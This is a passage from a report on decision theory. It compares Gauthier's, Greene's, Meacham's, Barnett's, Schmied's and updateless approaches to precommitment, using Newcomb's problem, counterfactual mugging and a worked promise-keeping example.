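A defender of Fisher replied that anyone who believed in such a snapshot should move the critical point back to before it, because the processes that later produced the agent also had dispositions, in a broad sense, which caused the agent's own. Another commenter answered that Fisher had set this case aside. Moving the point back restores +20 in the promise example. But the agent can no longer shape anything at that point, and one has to choose the point by looking at when the readings happen. An agent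 that doesn't know when they happen could only be safe by placing the point at the beginning of time. The defender mentioned this possibility too, but thought that an agent with limited resources has good reason to consider less of the universe.

Yudkowsky objected that Fisher's theory optimises dispositions from the outside, using a decision theory that the agent must already have. If choosing dispositions is a good idea, the agent could also choose dispositions to choose dispositions, and it is unclear why the process should stop after one step. He thought that the theory, like precommitment, gives control to one particular viewpoint. If the underlying theory is causal, the agent will still take both boxes when the snapshot is old enough, whereas under Yudkowsky's own theory the agent takes one box without any appeal to dispositions. The defender replied that a disposition to acquire a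 disposition is just another disposition, because it also leads to certain acts in certain circumstances. This seems a fair reply to the regress, but it doesn't settle which theory the agent should use to choose its disposition.

Another comment raised the compliance problem. An agent that has not bound itself seems to have no reason to care, when the time comes, whether it cultivated the disposition earlier. The defender replied that someone who breaks promises when it matters never had the disposition to keep them. This is correct as a point about the word "disposition", but it doesn't help an agent that is still deliberating over its last promise, because the agent will find out whether it has the disposition by deciding.

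Yudkowsky himself thought that needing to precommit is a wasteful second best. He held that a good decision theory should be reflectively consistent, meaning that an agent using it would not want to replace it with another. A commenter on the same post replied with a case about delegation. You submit a program to play single rounds of the prisoner's dilemma in a pool of programs that all follow Yudkowsky's theory. They know which theory your program follows, but in each match they assign equal probability to facing your program or one of their own kind. Each player gets 5 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 6 and the other player gets nothing.

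If you submit a causal decision theorist, the others reason that cooperating is worth 2.5 (half of 5 plus half of 0), because their own kind will also cooperate and your program will defect. Defecting is worth only 1, so they cooperate and your program gets 6. If you submit a program that follows Yudkowsky's theory, everyone cooperates and it gets 5. You should therefore submit the causal decision theorist, whichever theory you follow.

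Yudkowsky replied that the case falls outside the class of problems for which he had claimed consistency, because the other programs respond to both *how* yours decides and what it does. He also wondered whether those programs might defect against any causal decision theorist to remove the incentive to submit one, and he called this an open problem. As in Gauthier's population, a disposition's value depends on who else is there and how they respond, so a disposition that does well among one set of readers can lose to a different one when the readers change.

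### Rational dispositions and irrational acts

Parfit also has an objection that does not depend on timing. In a case he adapts from the economist Thomas Schelling, a robber threatens to kill a man's children unless he opens his safe. The man takes a drug that makes him temporarily insane, so the robber can see that threats are useless and will soon leave. Until the robber leaves, the man burns his manuscripts because he wants to preserve them, and beats his children because he loves them. Gauthier replied that these acts are useful because they convince the robber. Parfit then supposes that the robber saw the man take the drug and knows what it does. The acts now achieve nothing, but they still come from an advantageous disposition. Gauthier's view therefore implies that they are rational, which Parfit finds hard to believe.

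A defender of the standard theory of self-interest would also take the drug, and disagrees with Gauthier only about the acts that follow. Gauthier thought this disagreement had practical consequences. Discussing nuclear deterrence, he claimed that people who believed retaliation was irrational could not form the intention to retaliate, and so would lose the protection that the intention gives. Parfit grants that believing Gauthier's theory might then be useful, but denies that this would make it true.

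Gauthier originally argued that, under the standard theory of self-interest, people should adopt his theory instead. Parfit reports the philosopher Shelly Kagan's reply that if the standard theory is true, Gauthier's is false, because the two are incompatible, and if the standard theory is false, its implications about what to believe don't matter. Gauthier later argued for his view without this step, but Parfit thinks that the benefits of believing something are still no reason to think it true.

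The philosopher Richard Chappell made a related point in the LessWrong discussion of desirable dispositions. Observers may know everything about a person's character, in the ordinary sense, without knowing exactly what she would do in every situation. If they reward a disposition that is no more specific than this, we have to evaluate it separately from her acts. This applies to the promise example only if the benefactors reward something less specific than what the agent will actually do with its promises.

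Greene defends the opposite view most systematically, that success is the test of a theory of rationality. In Newcomb's problem, an imagined experiment that varies the *act* favours taking both boxes, while one that varies the *decision theory* favours taking one. Both experiments test causal effects, so in Greene's view the dispute is about which one to vary.

Greene compares decision theorists to pharmacologists, who want to know whether a treatment works and do not require it to follow from axioms. He draws on Schelling, who asked people to name heads or tails, with a prize if a partner in another room gave the same answer. Standard game theory gives no reason to prefer either answer, and people who pick at random win half the time. Most people say heads and win considerably more often. Schelling concluded that whatever rule works best in such situations is a rational rule, however one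 explains it.

An agent's beliefs may be mistaken, and Greene doesn't want to count bad luck or misinformation against the theory the agent follows. He therefore imagines a situation in which the agent's beliefs are accurate, and works out how followers of each theory would fare on average. For the promise example, this could be a large population with one meeting with a benefactor for every two agents.

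Kagan's reply doesn't affect this argument, because Greene doesn't start from the standard theory. The robber case isn't much of a problem for Greene either. Followers of the standard theory and followers of Gauthier's would both take the drug, burn the same manuscripts and save the same children. Greene's experiment would show no difference between them, so it would give no reason to call the burning rational. The case counts against Gauthier's rule that every act from a useful disposition is rational, but Greene doesn't need a claim that strong.

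The coconut case is harder. If people who make threats can tell who is willing to give in, and lapses like the one on the island are rare, a theory on which the man refuses and dies may do better on average. Greene would then have to accept that theory, and Parfit would regard that as a refutation.

In his dissertation, *Rationality and Success*, Greene (2013) proposed inceptive maximization, which he presents as completing the project that Gauthier started. The agent acts on the plan that would have maximized expected value "at the beginning", even if something else looks best now. Meacham and Barnett make similar proposals, on which an agent acts as it would have bound itself to act. Greene also argues that ordinary maximizers get into trouble because they are reliably predictable, and that earlier authors were wrong to define transparency in terms of visible beliefs, dispositions or intentions.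 This account suits an agent with unknown readers, since a reader can predict what it will do without looking into its mind. As with Fisher's critical point, the promise example yields +20 only if the beginning is earlier than every reading.

Greene judges norms for deciding by their success, by analogy with reliabilism, the theory that good ways of forming beliefs are those that reliably lead to true ones. He argues that good ways of deciding are those that reliably lead to what the agent values, given its beliefs. He predicts that people will come to adopt such norms if they have enough time and their circumstances vary enough, and he would explain this as people becoming more rational. Parfit could accept the prediction and still say that useful norms spread whether or not they are correct. Greene would have to reply that a norm's correctness consists only in its success. Some philosophers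 avoid choosing between these positions by treating the evaluation of acts and the evaluation of policies as separate questions.

A predictor might also reward people for holding a particular theory, regardless of what it leads them to do. Yudkowsky's post excludes such cases by considering only problems in which the payoff depends on the type of decision an agent makes and not on the exact algorithm behind it. Greene's test has no such restriction. If it covers these cases, someone rich enough could make any theory the rational one by paying people to hold it.

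## Acting as one would have bound oneself: Meacham and Barnett

Gauthier and Fisher changed the standard of rational action so that useful dispositions would lead to rational acts. A more conservative response keeps the original standard. On this view, an agent that does badly because it cannot commit in advance to its later acts has made no mistake.

### Satan's apple

Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne (2003) defend this view in *Bayesianism, Infinite Decisions, and Binding* with puzzles about infinite series of choices. In one, Satan cuts an apple into infinitely many pieces and offers them to Eve one at a time, faster and faster, so that she answers every offer in a finite time. She may take any finite number of pieces without penalty, but if she takes infinitely many, she has to leave the Garden of Eden.

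In *Binding and Its Consequences*, Meacham (2010) supposes that the first piece is worth 1/2 to Eve, the second 1/4 and so on, so that the whole apple is worth 1, and that leaving the Garden is worth −10. Suppose Eve thinks that her decision about one piece has no bearing on her decisions about the others. She has to leave only if she takes infinitely many pieces, and taking or refusing the first piece can't change whether she does, so she is better off by 1/2 if she takes it. The same reasoning applies to every later piece, so she takes them all and ends up with −9, when she could have had 0 by refusing them all.

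Resolving at the start to stop after a million pieces doesn't help Eve, because when she gets there one more piece is still an improvement. If she can instead bind herself, making it impossible to take more than a million, she gets nearly the whole apple and stays in the Garden. But the binding has to be extremely reliable. In a footnote, Arntzenius and colleagues credit Jamie Dreier with the point that even an independent one-in-ten-million chance of a lapse at each later piece would lead her, with probability 1, to take infinitely many.

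They conclude that if Eve cannot bind herself and her choices don't influence each other, rationality requires her to take every piece. To make this easier to accept, they replace her with an infinite series of advisors in separate cubicles, each of whom decides about one piece and cares only about Eve's interests. Advisor 37 cannot affect the other choices, so he should advise taking piece 37. They also reject the suggestion that each choice is rational but the series as a whole is not. They argue that a norm for whole series would not motivate anyone, because people face only one decision at a time.

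The promise example has a similar structure but only three choices. But Eve's acts together cause her loss, whereas breaking the promises doesn't cause the loss of any gift.

### The Binding Principle

Meacham states the general idea behind this defence as the Binding Principle: if a decision theory has a counterintuitive result only for agents who cannot bind themselves, the result doesn't count against the theory. Being able to bind oneself, for Meacham, means having extra options, each of which leads straight to the outcome of a complete plan, rather than having more willpower.

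Causal decision theorists may not welcome the principle's effect on the debate over Newcomb's problem. One-boxers ask why causal theorists aren't rich, and causal theorists often reply with cases in which evidential theorists end up poorer. Meacham takes such a case from a later paper by Arntzenius. The Yankees and the Red Sox play ten games, and the Yankees have a 90 percent chance of winning each one. A bet on the Yankees wins $1 or loses $2, and a bet on the Red Sox wins $2 or loses $1. Before each bet, an infallible predictor tells the bettor whether she will win it.

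A causal theorist ignores the predictor, since her bet has no effect on the game. She bets on the Yankees every time and can expect to finish $7 ahead. An evidential theorist who hears that she will win prefers the Red Sox, because a win then pays $2 instead of $1. She also prefers them if she hears that she will lose, because she then loses only $1. She therefore bets on the Red Sox all ten times and can expect to finish $7 behind.

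If the evidential theorist could bind herself before hearing the predictor, she would bind herself to bet on the Yankees and do as well as the causal theorist. By the Binding Principle, her losses therefore don't count against evidential decision theory. The causal theorist can't use this defense in Newcomb's problem if the predictor made the forecast before she was born. Nothing she could bind herself to would change the forecast, so she would still take both boxes and leave with $1,000.

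Meacham thinks the principle is false, and argues by comparison with a case called Death in Damascus. A man knows that Death has predicted whether he will be in Damascus or Aleppo tomorrow and will be waiting there. Whichever city he decides on, causal decision theory then favours the other. Some defenders of the theory answer that the problem disappears if the man can let a random device choose. But the device gives him an even chance of survival only if Death cannot predict it, and a man who has such a device is in a different and much better situation. Meacham objects that how this man fares does not excuse a theory that performs badly for a man without a device. Similarly, Eve faces a different problem if she can bind herself than if she cannot.

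He accepts the weaker claim that if no decision rule could avoid a bad result without binding, the result would not be the fault of any particular rule. He then constructs a rule that does avoid such results without binding, to show that this claim doesn't protect the standard theory.

### Cohesive decision theory

Meacham's rule, cohesive decision theory, tells an agent to perform the act that it would have wanted to bind itself to. The agent starts from its initial credences, which are the degrees of belief it had before learning anything, and its initial utilities. It uses them to calculate the expected utility of every policy:

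CoEU(π) = Σ ic(w : π) × iu(w)

Here π is a policy, the sum is over the ways w the world could be, ic gives the initial credences, and iu gives the initial utilities. The agent finds the policy with the highest value and performs the act that this policy assigns to its present situation.

An agent that follows this rule still uses what it learns. In the umbrella case, the best policy by its initial credences may be to follow the forecast, so the agent takes an umbrella when it hears that rain is coming. The forecast determines which part of the policy applies but doesn't change which policy counts as best.

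The colon in the formula is a placeholder. In the evidential version of the theory, ic(w : π) is the initial probability of w given that the agent follows π. In the causal version, it is the initial probability that w would come about if the agent were to follow π.

Suppose an agent in the promise example uses the causal version, with initial credences that date from before every reading. The policy of keeping the promises is then worth the full 20, so the agent keeps all three. It keeps them even if it has seen a complete list of its gifts and knows that no more will come, because the list does not affect how it ranks policies.

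The answer can change if a reading comes before the initial credences. Following a policy cannot bring about a gift that someone settled before the agent had any beliefs, just as binding cannot change a forecast made before one's birth. If b is the expected number of benefactors who read the agent that early, the policy is worth

100 × (0.5 − b) − 30

which is positive only when b is below 0.2. If all the readings before the agent's first reflection also came before its initial credences, b is 0.25 and the value is −5 again.

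The evidential version normally counts these gifts too, since following the policy is evidence that early benefactors predicted it. It doesn't count them if the agent's initial credences already include the result. Meacham considers an agent in a Newcomb problem who starts out knowing what is in the boxes. Her policy gives her no evidence about their contents, so she takes both. Meacham doesn't think this is a problem for the evidential version, because the agent never expected to do better by taking one box. Likewise, an agent in the promise example that started out knowing the results of all the early readings would value the policy at −5.

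### Which credences are the initial ones?

In a footnote, Meacham considers what "initial credences" should mean. He prefers to interpret them as what he calls ur-priors, the credences an agent ought to have if it had no evidence. They could also be the first beliefs the agent ever had, but giving those a special role seems arbitrary. Dennis Whitcomb suggested a third option to him, which is to use the initial credences of an ideal subject in the agent's situation.

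Ur-priors describe a state of information and need not be tied to a date. They free the agent from relying on what it happened to believe as an infant, but they don't make the readings happen any later. The causal version still needs a specified time from which the agent's policy can affect the world.

A variant of the theory is for agents that don't know their own initial credences or whose values have changed. It replaces the initial utilities with the current ones, u, and averages over the initial credences that the agent now thinks it may have had:

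CoEU₂(π) = Σᵢ cr(icᵢ) × Σ icᵢ(w : π) × u(w)

The inner sum is the policy's value under one candidate for the agent's initial credences, and cr(icᵢ) is the agent's present confidence in that candidate. Suppose the agent is equally confident that it initially expected 0.5 benefactors and that it initially expected 0.2. The policy is worth 20 under the first set of credences and −10 under the second. The average is 5, so the agent keeps its promises.

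The same footnote extends the theory from one agent at different times to many agents. A global policy assigns a policy to every possible agent, and each agent follows its part of the best global policy. This could help Eve's advisors, who all want the same thing. It is less promising for the prisoner's dilemma, because Meacham's formula uses a single utility function. If each player uses their own, each will rank highest a global policy on which only the other cooperates.

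Several people asked Meacham why an agent should do what looks reasonable by its initial credences when it has better ones now. He replies that if "reasonable" means maximizing expected utility in the standard way, the question assumes what it is meant to show. If it means following cohesive decision theory, the agent *is* doing what is reasonable given its current credences. He justifies the theory by saying that it gives intuitively correct answers. This justification won't persuade a causal theorist whose intuition at the cash machine is to keep the $1,000.

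Meacham also admits that the theory has strange results of its own. He describes an alcoholic who enjoys the atmosphere of the local bar but expects to start drinking if she goes there. Cohesive decision theory evaluates policies on the assumption that the agent follows them completely. The best policy is therefore to go and not drink, so the theory recommends going to the bar, even though she believes she will probably drink once she is there.

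### Resolute choice

McClennen's theory of resolute choice is a forerunner of these proposals. In *Rationality and Dynamic Choice* (1990), he argued that a rational agent carries out the plan it resolved on, even if another act has come to look better. Cohesive decision theory doesn't require an earlier resolution, so it also covers an agent that had no forewarning.

Resolute choice gives a firmer answer in Satan's apple than Meacham's theory does. The first n pieces together are worth 1 − 1/2ⁿ, which approaches 1 but never reaches it, so there is no best number of pieces to take. Meacham deals with this by allowing any option that comes close enough to the upper limit. His theory therefore permits Eve to stop after a million pieces or after two million, and for every piece, some permitted policy has her take it. If she consults the theory afresh at each offer, it never forbids her to go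 on, whereas a resolute Eve who planned to stop after a million has to stop there.

Arntzenius and colleagues would say that her plan gives her no reason to refuse the next piece. In *Commitment and Resoluteness in Rational Choice*, Andreou surveys attempts to show that a rational agent can still be resolute. Some hold that it can be rational not to reconsider a plan, in which case the agent never considers whether to take the next piece. Others evaluate ways of deliberating instead of acts, and argue that it is rational to follow a beneficial way of deliberating even against one's present preferences. The second approach is close to Gauthier's and faces the same objection from Parfit, that a useful procedure can still lead to irrational acts.

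### Barnett's policy node

Barnett's Oxford student thesis, *What decision theory provides the best procedure for identifying the best action*, develops policy-based causal decision theory. The theory uses causal graphs, in which each node stands for a variable and arrows run from causes to effects. Intervening on a node means setting its value directly, which affects the variables downstream and leaves those upstream unchanged.

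In Barnett's graph of Newcomb's problem, one arrow runs from the agent's policy to its act and another from its policy to the prediction. The prediction determines what is in the opaque box. Causal decision theory intervenes on the act, and since the prediction is not downstream of the act, it stays fixed. Barnett keeps the same graph but intervenes on the policy:

EU(a) = Σ Cr(o | do(POLICY = πₐ)) × U(o)

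The sum is over the possible outcomes o, Cr is the agent's credence function, and U is its utility function. Here πₐ means being the kind of agent that performs act a in the present decision problem, and "do" marks the intervention.

In Newcomb's problem, this formula gives the same values as evidential decision theory, but the two theories give different results in the case of the gene that causes both cancer and a liking for cigarettes. The gene is causally prior to the policy, so changing the policy doesn't affect the gene, and Barnett's theory permits smoking. An evidential method of choosing policies would recommend abstaining, which is why Barnett prefers a causal method.

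A causal decision theorist will object that the agent can't intervene on its policy now, because the policy was already in place when the predictor examined it. Barnett reports the philosopher James Joyce's view that a causal agent can only wish it had the options open to one-boxers. Barnett replies that a policy is just a collection of decision problems paired with acts, so an agent free to choose the act is also free to choose between policies that differ in that act. On this account, choosing one box is also choosing to *have been* the kind of agent that takes one box. Most of the theory's advantage over causal decision theory depends on this step, and someone who thinks control only runs forward in time has little reason to accept it.

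### Where the policy node sits in time

The theory needs a limit on how far back the policy reaches. Hilary Greaves, who supervised the thesis, pointed out that in a deterministic universe the initial state already fixes what every agent will do, so one could identify the policy with that state. Barnett answers that the node stands for the earliest physical thing that faithfully implements the agent's decision procedure. This is some collection of neurons for a human, and the original source code for an artificial agent, even if someone first wrote it on a napkin. An artificial agent controls its code in the relevant sense, but it doesn't control the person who wrote it.

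This makes an agent's history important. Suppose two students each build an agent, and the agents use the same procedure and have to play a prisoner's dilemma against each other. If both students copied the procedure from a professor's whiteboard, the writing on the whiteboard is the policy node for both agents. Each agent's choice of policy then affects what the other does, so they should cooperate. If the professor only told the students to use their favourite decision theory and they happened to choose the same one, there are two separate policy nodes. Neither agent influences the other, so both should defect.

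The position of the node also explains a disagreement over a blackmail case that Barnett takes from Soares and Fallenstein. A researcher who has read an artificial agent's original code can release a virus that will cost each of them $150 unless the agent pays $100. The researcher will release it only if confident that the agent will pay. Before the researcher decides, the agent can modify itself so that it never pays. An agent that follows causal decision theory treats the researcher's decision as fixed. If the virus comes with probability p, the agent's expected loss is $150p if it modifies itself and $100p if it doesn't, so it leaves itself unmodified.

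Soares and Fallenstein thought that a causal agent would make the same mistake even if it chose policies, because it can no longer change the code that the researcher read. Barnett disagrees, arguing that the original code is the policy node, so an agent that chooses never to pay also chooses what the researcher read, and the blackmail doesn't happen.

In the promise example, a benefactor who examined the agent's original code counts towards the value of the policy, even if this happened long before the agent first reflected on anything, but one who predicted the agent from its designers' character before they had written any code does not. The policy is worth 20 if all the early benefactors examined the code, and −5 if they all relied on the designers' character. The rule is harder to apply to people, because it is unclear at what age a person's neurons first implement the procedure that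 she uses as an adult. Barnett admits to a related worry that, in the smoker's case, it seems arbitrary where to draw the line between her policy and the things that influence it.

Barnett presents this concern with time as an advantage over Meacham's view. Following Greene, Barnett argues that people who think about Newcomb's problem are reasoning from an earlier *time*, and that discarding all of one's evidence loses information that may be relevant. Policy-based causal decision theory instead uses the agent's current credences, but with a large exception, since it ignores anything the agent has observed since the policy node. Parfit's traveller pays at the cash machine because she ignores that she is already home, and the driver can rely on this. The same exception commits Barnett's agent to paying for rewards that it could have received only if a coin had landed the other way. Barnett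 accepts this too, but admits to knowing of no compelling argument for paying in that case when it is considered on its own.

### Greaves' gym

Yudkowsky and Soares's principle, that an agent should act as though bound whenever it would be rational to bind itself, does not always hold. Barnett shows this with a kind of case that Greaves suggested. On 1 January, a gym offers an agent a year's membership for $600. The agent values the membership at $550. Last year the gym promised a $100 discount to anyone who preregistered. The agent can't remember whether it preregistered, and assigns probability p to having done so.

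| | Preregistered | Did not preregister |
|---|---|---|
| Sign up | +50 | −50 |
| Don't sign up | 0 | 0 |

Signing up has an expected value of 50p − 50(1 − p) = 100p − 50 dollars, so the agent should sign up only if p is at least one half. But last year, the best plan was to preregister and then sign up, for a gain of $50. An agent that always acts as though it had bound itself to the best plan will sign up however small p is. If p is 0.1, its expected loss from signing up is $40.

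Meacham's cohesive decision theory seems to give this bad advice. His policies cover every decision the agent faces, including last year's, and the best one is to preregister and then sign up. As in the case of the alcoholic, the mistake is to assume that the agent follows the rest of the policy, though here the assumption is about the agent's past decisions rather than future ones.

Barnett avoids the mistake by treating two policies as different only if they differ on the act the agent is deciding on now. That leaves two policies, signing up and not signing up. Neither implies anything about what the agent did last year, so the probability of having preregistered is p under both, and the value of signing up is again 100p − 50.

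One could object that this way of dividing up policies is ad hoc. If the agent distinguished "preregister and sign up" from "don't preregister but sign up", then under the theory it should again sign up whatever the value of p. Barnett replies that the problem rules out this distinction, because an agent that is really uncertain whether it preregistered has to treat that act as something its present choice of policy doesn't control. The principle about binding then holds only for agents that aren't really uncertain about their past acts.

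This seems the right answer about the gym, but it also means that whether an agent should keep a promise can depend on how likely it thinks it is that it kept earlier ones. Suppose that the agent in the promise example has reached the last promise and cannot remember whether it kept the other two, and that benefactors reward only agents that keep all three. If the agent thinks it kept the first two with probability q, and treats this as independent of what it chooses now, keeping the last promise is worth 50q − 10. It should keep the promise if q is above 0.2 and break it otherwise. Two agents that both use Barnett's theory can therefore have reason to act differently because one trusts its past conduct more than the other does.

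### One general commitment

Schmied, in *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as "commitment theory"*, starts from a blackmailer who is very good at predicting people and who makes a threat only if he expects the victim to pay. Everyone agrees that it would be good to bind oneself in advance not to pay. To cover all such cases, Schmied proposes committing now, once and for all, to do whatever it would have been good to have committed to. He calls this the great commitment.

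Schmied leaves open what it means for something to be "good to have been precommitted to" and assigns the question to a field he calls commitment theory. To apply the commitment, an agent would need to know when the imagined earlier commitment takes place, which probabilities to use, and how much of its past conduct to take for granted. In the gym case, "it would have been good to commit to preregistering and signing up" and "it would have been good to commit to signing up only if p is at least one half" are both true, but they imply different actions when p is small. Schmied also treats the choice between causal and evidential reasoning as a separate matter.

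Schmied does not claim that keeping the commitment is always rational. On his account, decision theory is about which choices are rational, and commitment theory is about how we should "force our future selves to be irrational". Someone who has made the commitment pays at the cash machine out of loyalty to her past self, much as a person may get up early because she told herself to the night before. Schmied thinks this makes the recommendations easier to accept, even in extreme cases where the commitment requires the agent to die. He says it is an empirical question whether anyone could keep the commitment in such cases.

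This answer to the compliance problem differs from that of Meacham and Barnett, who both say that the act itself is rational. It resembles Parfit's view that one can have good reason to make oneself act irrationally. But Parfit would ask whether the commitment is worth making, and here Schmied's claim that it is good by definition goes too far. In the promise example, a commitment that covers those promises has a causal value of −5 if the agent makes it on first reflection. A causal decision theorist would prefer a narrower commitment that excludes rewards already settled.

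Schmied answers that hardly anyone faces this difficulty, because nobody has been predicting people accurately enough to tell in advance who would make the commitment. That is plausible for humans, but less so for an artificial agent whose original code others can read. Schmied also thinks commitment theory ultimately fails, because we can't avoid metaphysical questions such as whether the situations an agent might have been in are real. He prefers an updateless form of evidential decision theory.

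## Updateless decision theory: choosing one policy for all observations

Wei Dai arrived at nearly the same rule as Meacham, but by asking how to program an artificial agent rather than what an agent would have bound itself to do. Dai (2009), in *Towards a New Decision Theory*, imagines a decision algorithm that knows its own source code. The algorithm receives all its memories and sensory data as input and has to return an output. Dai treats the universe as a program that runs this algorithm somewhere inside it, and the agent may be unsure which program the universe is. For each output it could return, the agent estimates how the candidate universes would run, and it returns the output with the best expected result. Dai leaves open how the agent makes these estimates, supposing only that it has a "mathematical intuition" for them.

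The theory is called updateless because the agent never revises its probabilities in response to its input. It can still respond to evidence. In one of Dai's examples, an urn holds five red and five white balls. Before each draw, the agent states a probability that the next ball will be red, and a scoring rule rewards accuracy. The policy with the best average score over all possible draw orders is to state the fraction of the remaining balls that are red. An agent with this policy starts at 1/2 and goes to 4/9 if the first ball is red, just as it would if it had updated.

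In the first version of the theory, an agent chose an output only for the input it had received, which causes trouble when copies of the agent have to coordinate. Suppose that copies 1 and 2 win a prize only if they give different answers. A copy that considers only its own input has no reason to prefer one answer to the other, but the copies win if both follow the rule "1 says A, 2 says B". In 2010 Dai changed the theory so that the agent chooses the whole mapping from inputs to outputs. *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory* (McAllister 2011) describes how the agent in the revised version can calculate the best mapping once, before it has any input, and afterwards only needs to look up its answer. Arbital's *Updateless decision theories* credits the idea jointly to Dai and Vladimir Nesov.

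### The finite version

Fallenstein's *SUDT* (2014) keeps the structure of the theory and drops the programs. The name stands for "simple updateless decision theory". A problem has these parts:

- W is the set of possible worlds, and P(w) is the prior probability of world w.
- S is the set of situations in which the agent may have to decide. A situation s consists of all the information the agent would have there, including its memories.
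- A(s) is the set of acts open to the agent in s.
- π is a policy, which assigns to every situation s an act from A(s).
- o(w, π) is the outcome if the world is w and the agent follows π.
- u gives the utility of each outcome.

The value of a policy is its average utility over the worlds in W:

EU(π) = Σ P(w) × u(o(w, π))

As in cohesive decision theory, the agent then performs the act that the best policy assigns to its present situation.

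Meacham has to say whether the probability of a world depends on the policy causally or evidentially. Here, whoever sets up the problem has to specify this in the function o. The formula also doesn't represent which situations arise in which worlds, so what the agent *would* do in a situation can change the outcome in a world where that situation never arises. One commenter on *SUDT* points out that the model puts all chance events before all acts. If a coin is tossed after the agent acts, w has to specify how the coin would land after each act.

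For the promise example, let W contain two equally likely worlds, one with a single benefactor and one with none. An agent that keeps its promises gets 100 − 30 = 70 in the first world and −30 in the second:

EU(keep) = 0.5 × 70 + 0.5 × (−30) = +20

Breaking the promises is worth 0 in both worlds, so of these two policies the agent should choose to keep them.

If the agent will learn whether its world contains a benefactor before any promise falls due, it could also choose to keep its promises only if there is one. If the benefactor rewards this selective policy, the policy is worth 0.5 × 70 = 35, more than keeping every promise. But the benefactor may reward only agents that would keep their promises even in a world without benefactors. The selective agent then gets no gift but still keeps its promises in the benefactor's world, so its policy is worth 0.5 × (−30) = −15. In that case, the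 best policy is again to keep every promise, for +20. The agent should then keep its promises and lose 30 even when it knows that it is in the world without benefactors, because this policy earns it gifts in the other world.

### Counterfactual mugging

*Counterfactual Mugging* (Nesov, 2009) gives an example that isolates this feature. Omega, an honest being who predicts people extremely well, tosses a fair coin. If it lands tails, Omega asks the agent for $100. If it lands heads, Omega gives the agent $10,000 only if it predicts that the agent would have paid on tails. The agent first learns of this after the coin has landed tails, and will never meet Omega again.

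| Policy | Heads | Tails | Value before the toss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay when asked | +10,000 | −100 | 0.5 × 10,000 − 0.5 × 100 = 4,950 |
| Refuse | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Paying has an expected value of 4,950 before the toss and −100 after it. An updateless agent pays. Causal and evidential decision theorists refuse, but the LessWrong wiki's *Updateless Decision Theory* notes that both would have agreed to the deal if asked beforehand.

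This is a harder test than Newcomb's problem or Parfit's hitchhiker because the agent who pays Omega gets nothing in return. In the other two cases, the traveller who pays at the cash machine is alive, and someone who takes one box usually has a million dollars.

One commenter on Nesov's post offers a more familiar case. A lottery company arrives at your house with its last two tickets, one of which must win $10,000. You are out, so your neighbour Bob buys one for you with $100 of his own, and it loses. Most people would pay Bob back. But other commenters pointed out that Bob is a friend, and that paying him encourages similar favours. Bob would also presumably have handed over the winnings even if you were not the sort of person to pay for a losing ticket. Nesov's case has none of these features, so the intuition about Bob doesn't carry over.

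Defenders of paying sometimes use a variant in which Omega asks for $100 however the coin lands, and gives $10,000 if it predicts that the agent would have paid on the other side. An agent that pays on both sides is certain to gain $9,900, while one that always refuses gets nothing. The variant seems to show that an agent can lose real money by considering only the world it knows it is in, but it supports less than its defenders want. An agent whose acts on the two sides are correlated can pay here for ordinary reasons, because paying is linked to a prize it actually receives, and still refuse in the original case.

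Updating and choosing a policy can also lead to different actions when the agent's observation leaves both results of the coin toss possible. In an example from *SUDT*, a million people with the same goals sit in separate rooms. A biased coin has one chance in a thousand of landing heads. If it does, Omega asks all of them to say "heads" or "tails", and the outcome is good only if everyone says "heads". If the coin lands tails, Omega asks one person at random, and the outcome is good if she says "tails". Someone who hears the question should think that the coin landed heads, at odds of about 1,000 to 1, because she would almost certainly not have been the one person chosen after tails. If everyone acts on those odds and says "heads", the chance of a good outcome is one in a thousand, compared with 999 in a thousand if everyone has the policy of saying "tails".

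An updating agent may be able to get this right. A commenter discussing a similar case argues that each person should count only her share of responsibility for a joint decision. If the coin landed heads, that share is one in a million, which brings the odds of 1,000 to 1 back down to 1 to 1,000. This correction doesn't help in counterfactual mugging, because the agent there is certain that the coin landed tails.

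The theory's answer to counterfactual mugging also depends on what the agent cares about. Another commenter describes an agent who gives no weight to worlds he knows he isn't in, and so refuses to act for their benefit. Fallenstein replies that an agent with those values should refuse under the theory, since it takes utilities as given. One could even express updating as a claim about values, by giving the same constant utility to every world in which the agent does not face the decision. This reproduces the updating agent's choice in counterfactual mugging. But if the agent's choice determines whether it will exist to face the decision at all, the size of that constant affects what it should do, and ordinary updating has nothing that corresponds to the constant. Dai has been unsure that the theory handles the mugging correctly. Two copies of an updateless agent care equally about copy 1,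 whereas two copies of a selfish human would each care more about themselves.

### Logical dependence

The +20 for the promise example assumes that even a benefactor who read the agent before it existed would have given nothing to an agent that breaks its promises. Soares and Fallenstein (2014) give the intended justification in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, where they present updateless decision theory as a combination of two ideas. The first is to choose policies, and the second is to treat a choice as the output of a decision algorithm and consider what would change if that algorithm's output were different, wherever anything runs it. Yudkowsky and Soares build functional decision theory on the second idea, and call the way outcomes depend on the algorithm's output "subjunctive dependence". This report calls it logical dependence.

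*Critiques of FDT Often Stem From Confusion About Newcomblike Problems* (2025) uses a calculator to illustrate how two things can agree without either causing the other. If you predict that a calculator will show 76 when someone enters 34 + 42, your prediction and the display agree because both depend on the sum of those numbers. Similarly, when a predictor works through an agent's reasoning, the prediction and the agent's choice depend on the same function.

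Functions have no dates, so the timing of the prediction doesn't matter. An updateless agent can therefore take one box even if the predictor relied on Drescher's snapshot from before humans evolved, and it doesn't need a critical point or a policy node. It also refuses to pay the blackmailer who has read its original code. Soares and Fallenstein expect a causal agent to pay this blackmailer, even if that agent chooses policies.

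Taking past decisions into account in this way has consequences that are harder to accept. In *On Functional Decision Theory* (2018), Schwarz describes a man who is deciding whether to have children and knows that they would make his life miserable. He has reason to believe that his father faced the same choice and followed functional decision theory. If the theory recommended against having children, he would probably not exist, and he values existing even if he is miserable. So he should have children according to the theory, and people in his position who follow it lead worse lives than causal decision theorists do.

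The relation also fails to cover many predictions. In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (2019), William MacAskill supposes that Scots tend to take one box and the English tend to take both, and that the predictor knows only where someone comes from. This predictor isn't running anyone's algorithm, so on the natural reading, functional decision theory treats the link as a mere correlation and recommends taking both boxes. Yet the case for taking one box didn't seem to depend on how the predictor made the forecast. A defender could accept this result, but then the theory recovers fewer of the rewards. In the promise example, suppose that a fraction d of the expected benefactors model the agent's reasoning and the others judge the agent by its origins. Keeping the promises is then worth 50d − 30, which is positive only if d is above 0.6.

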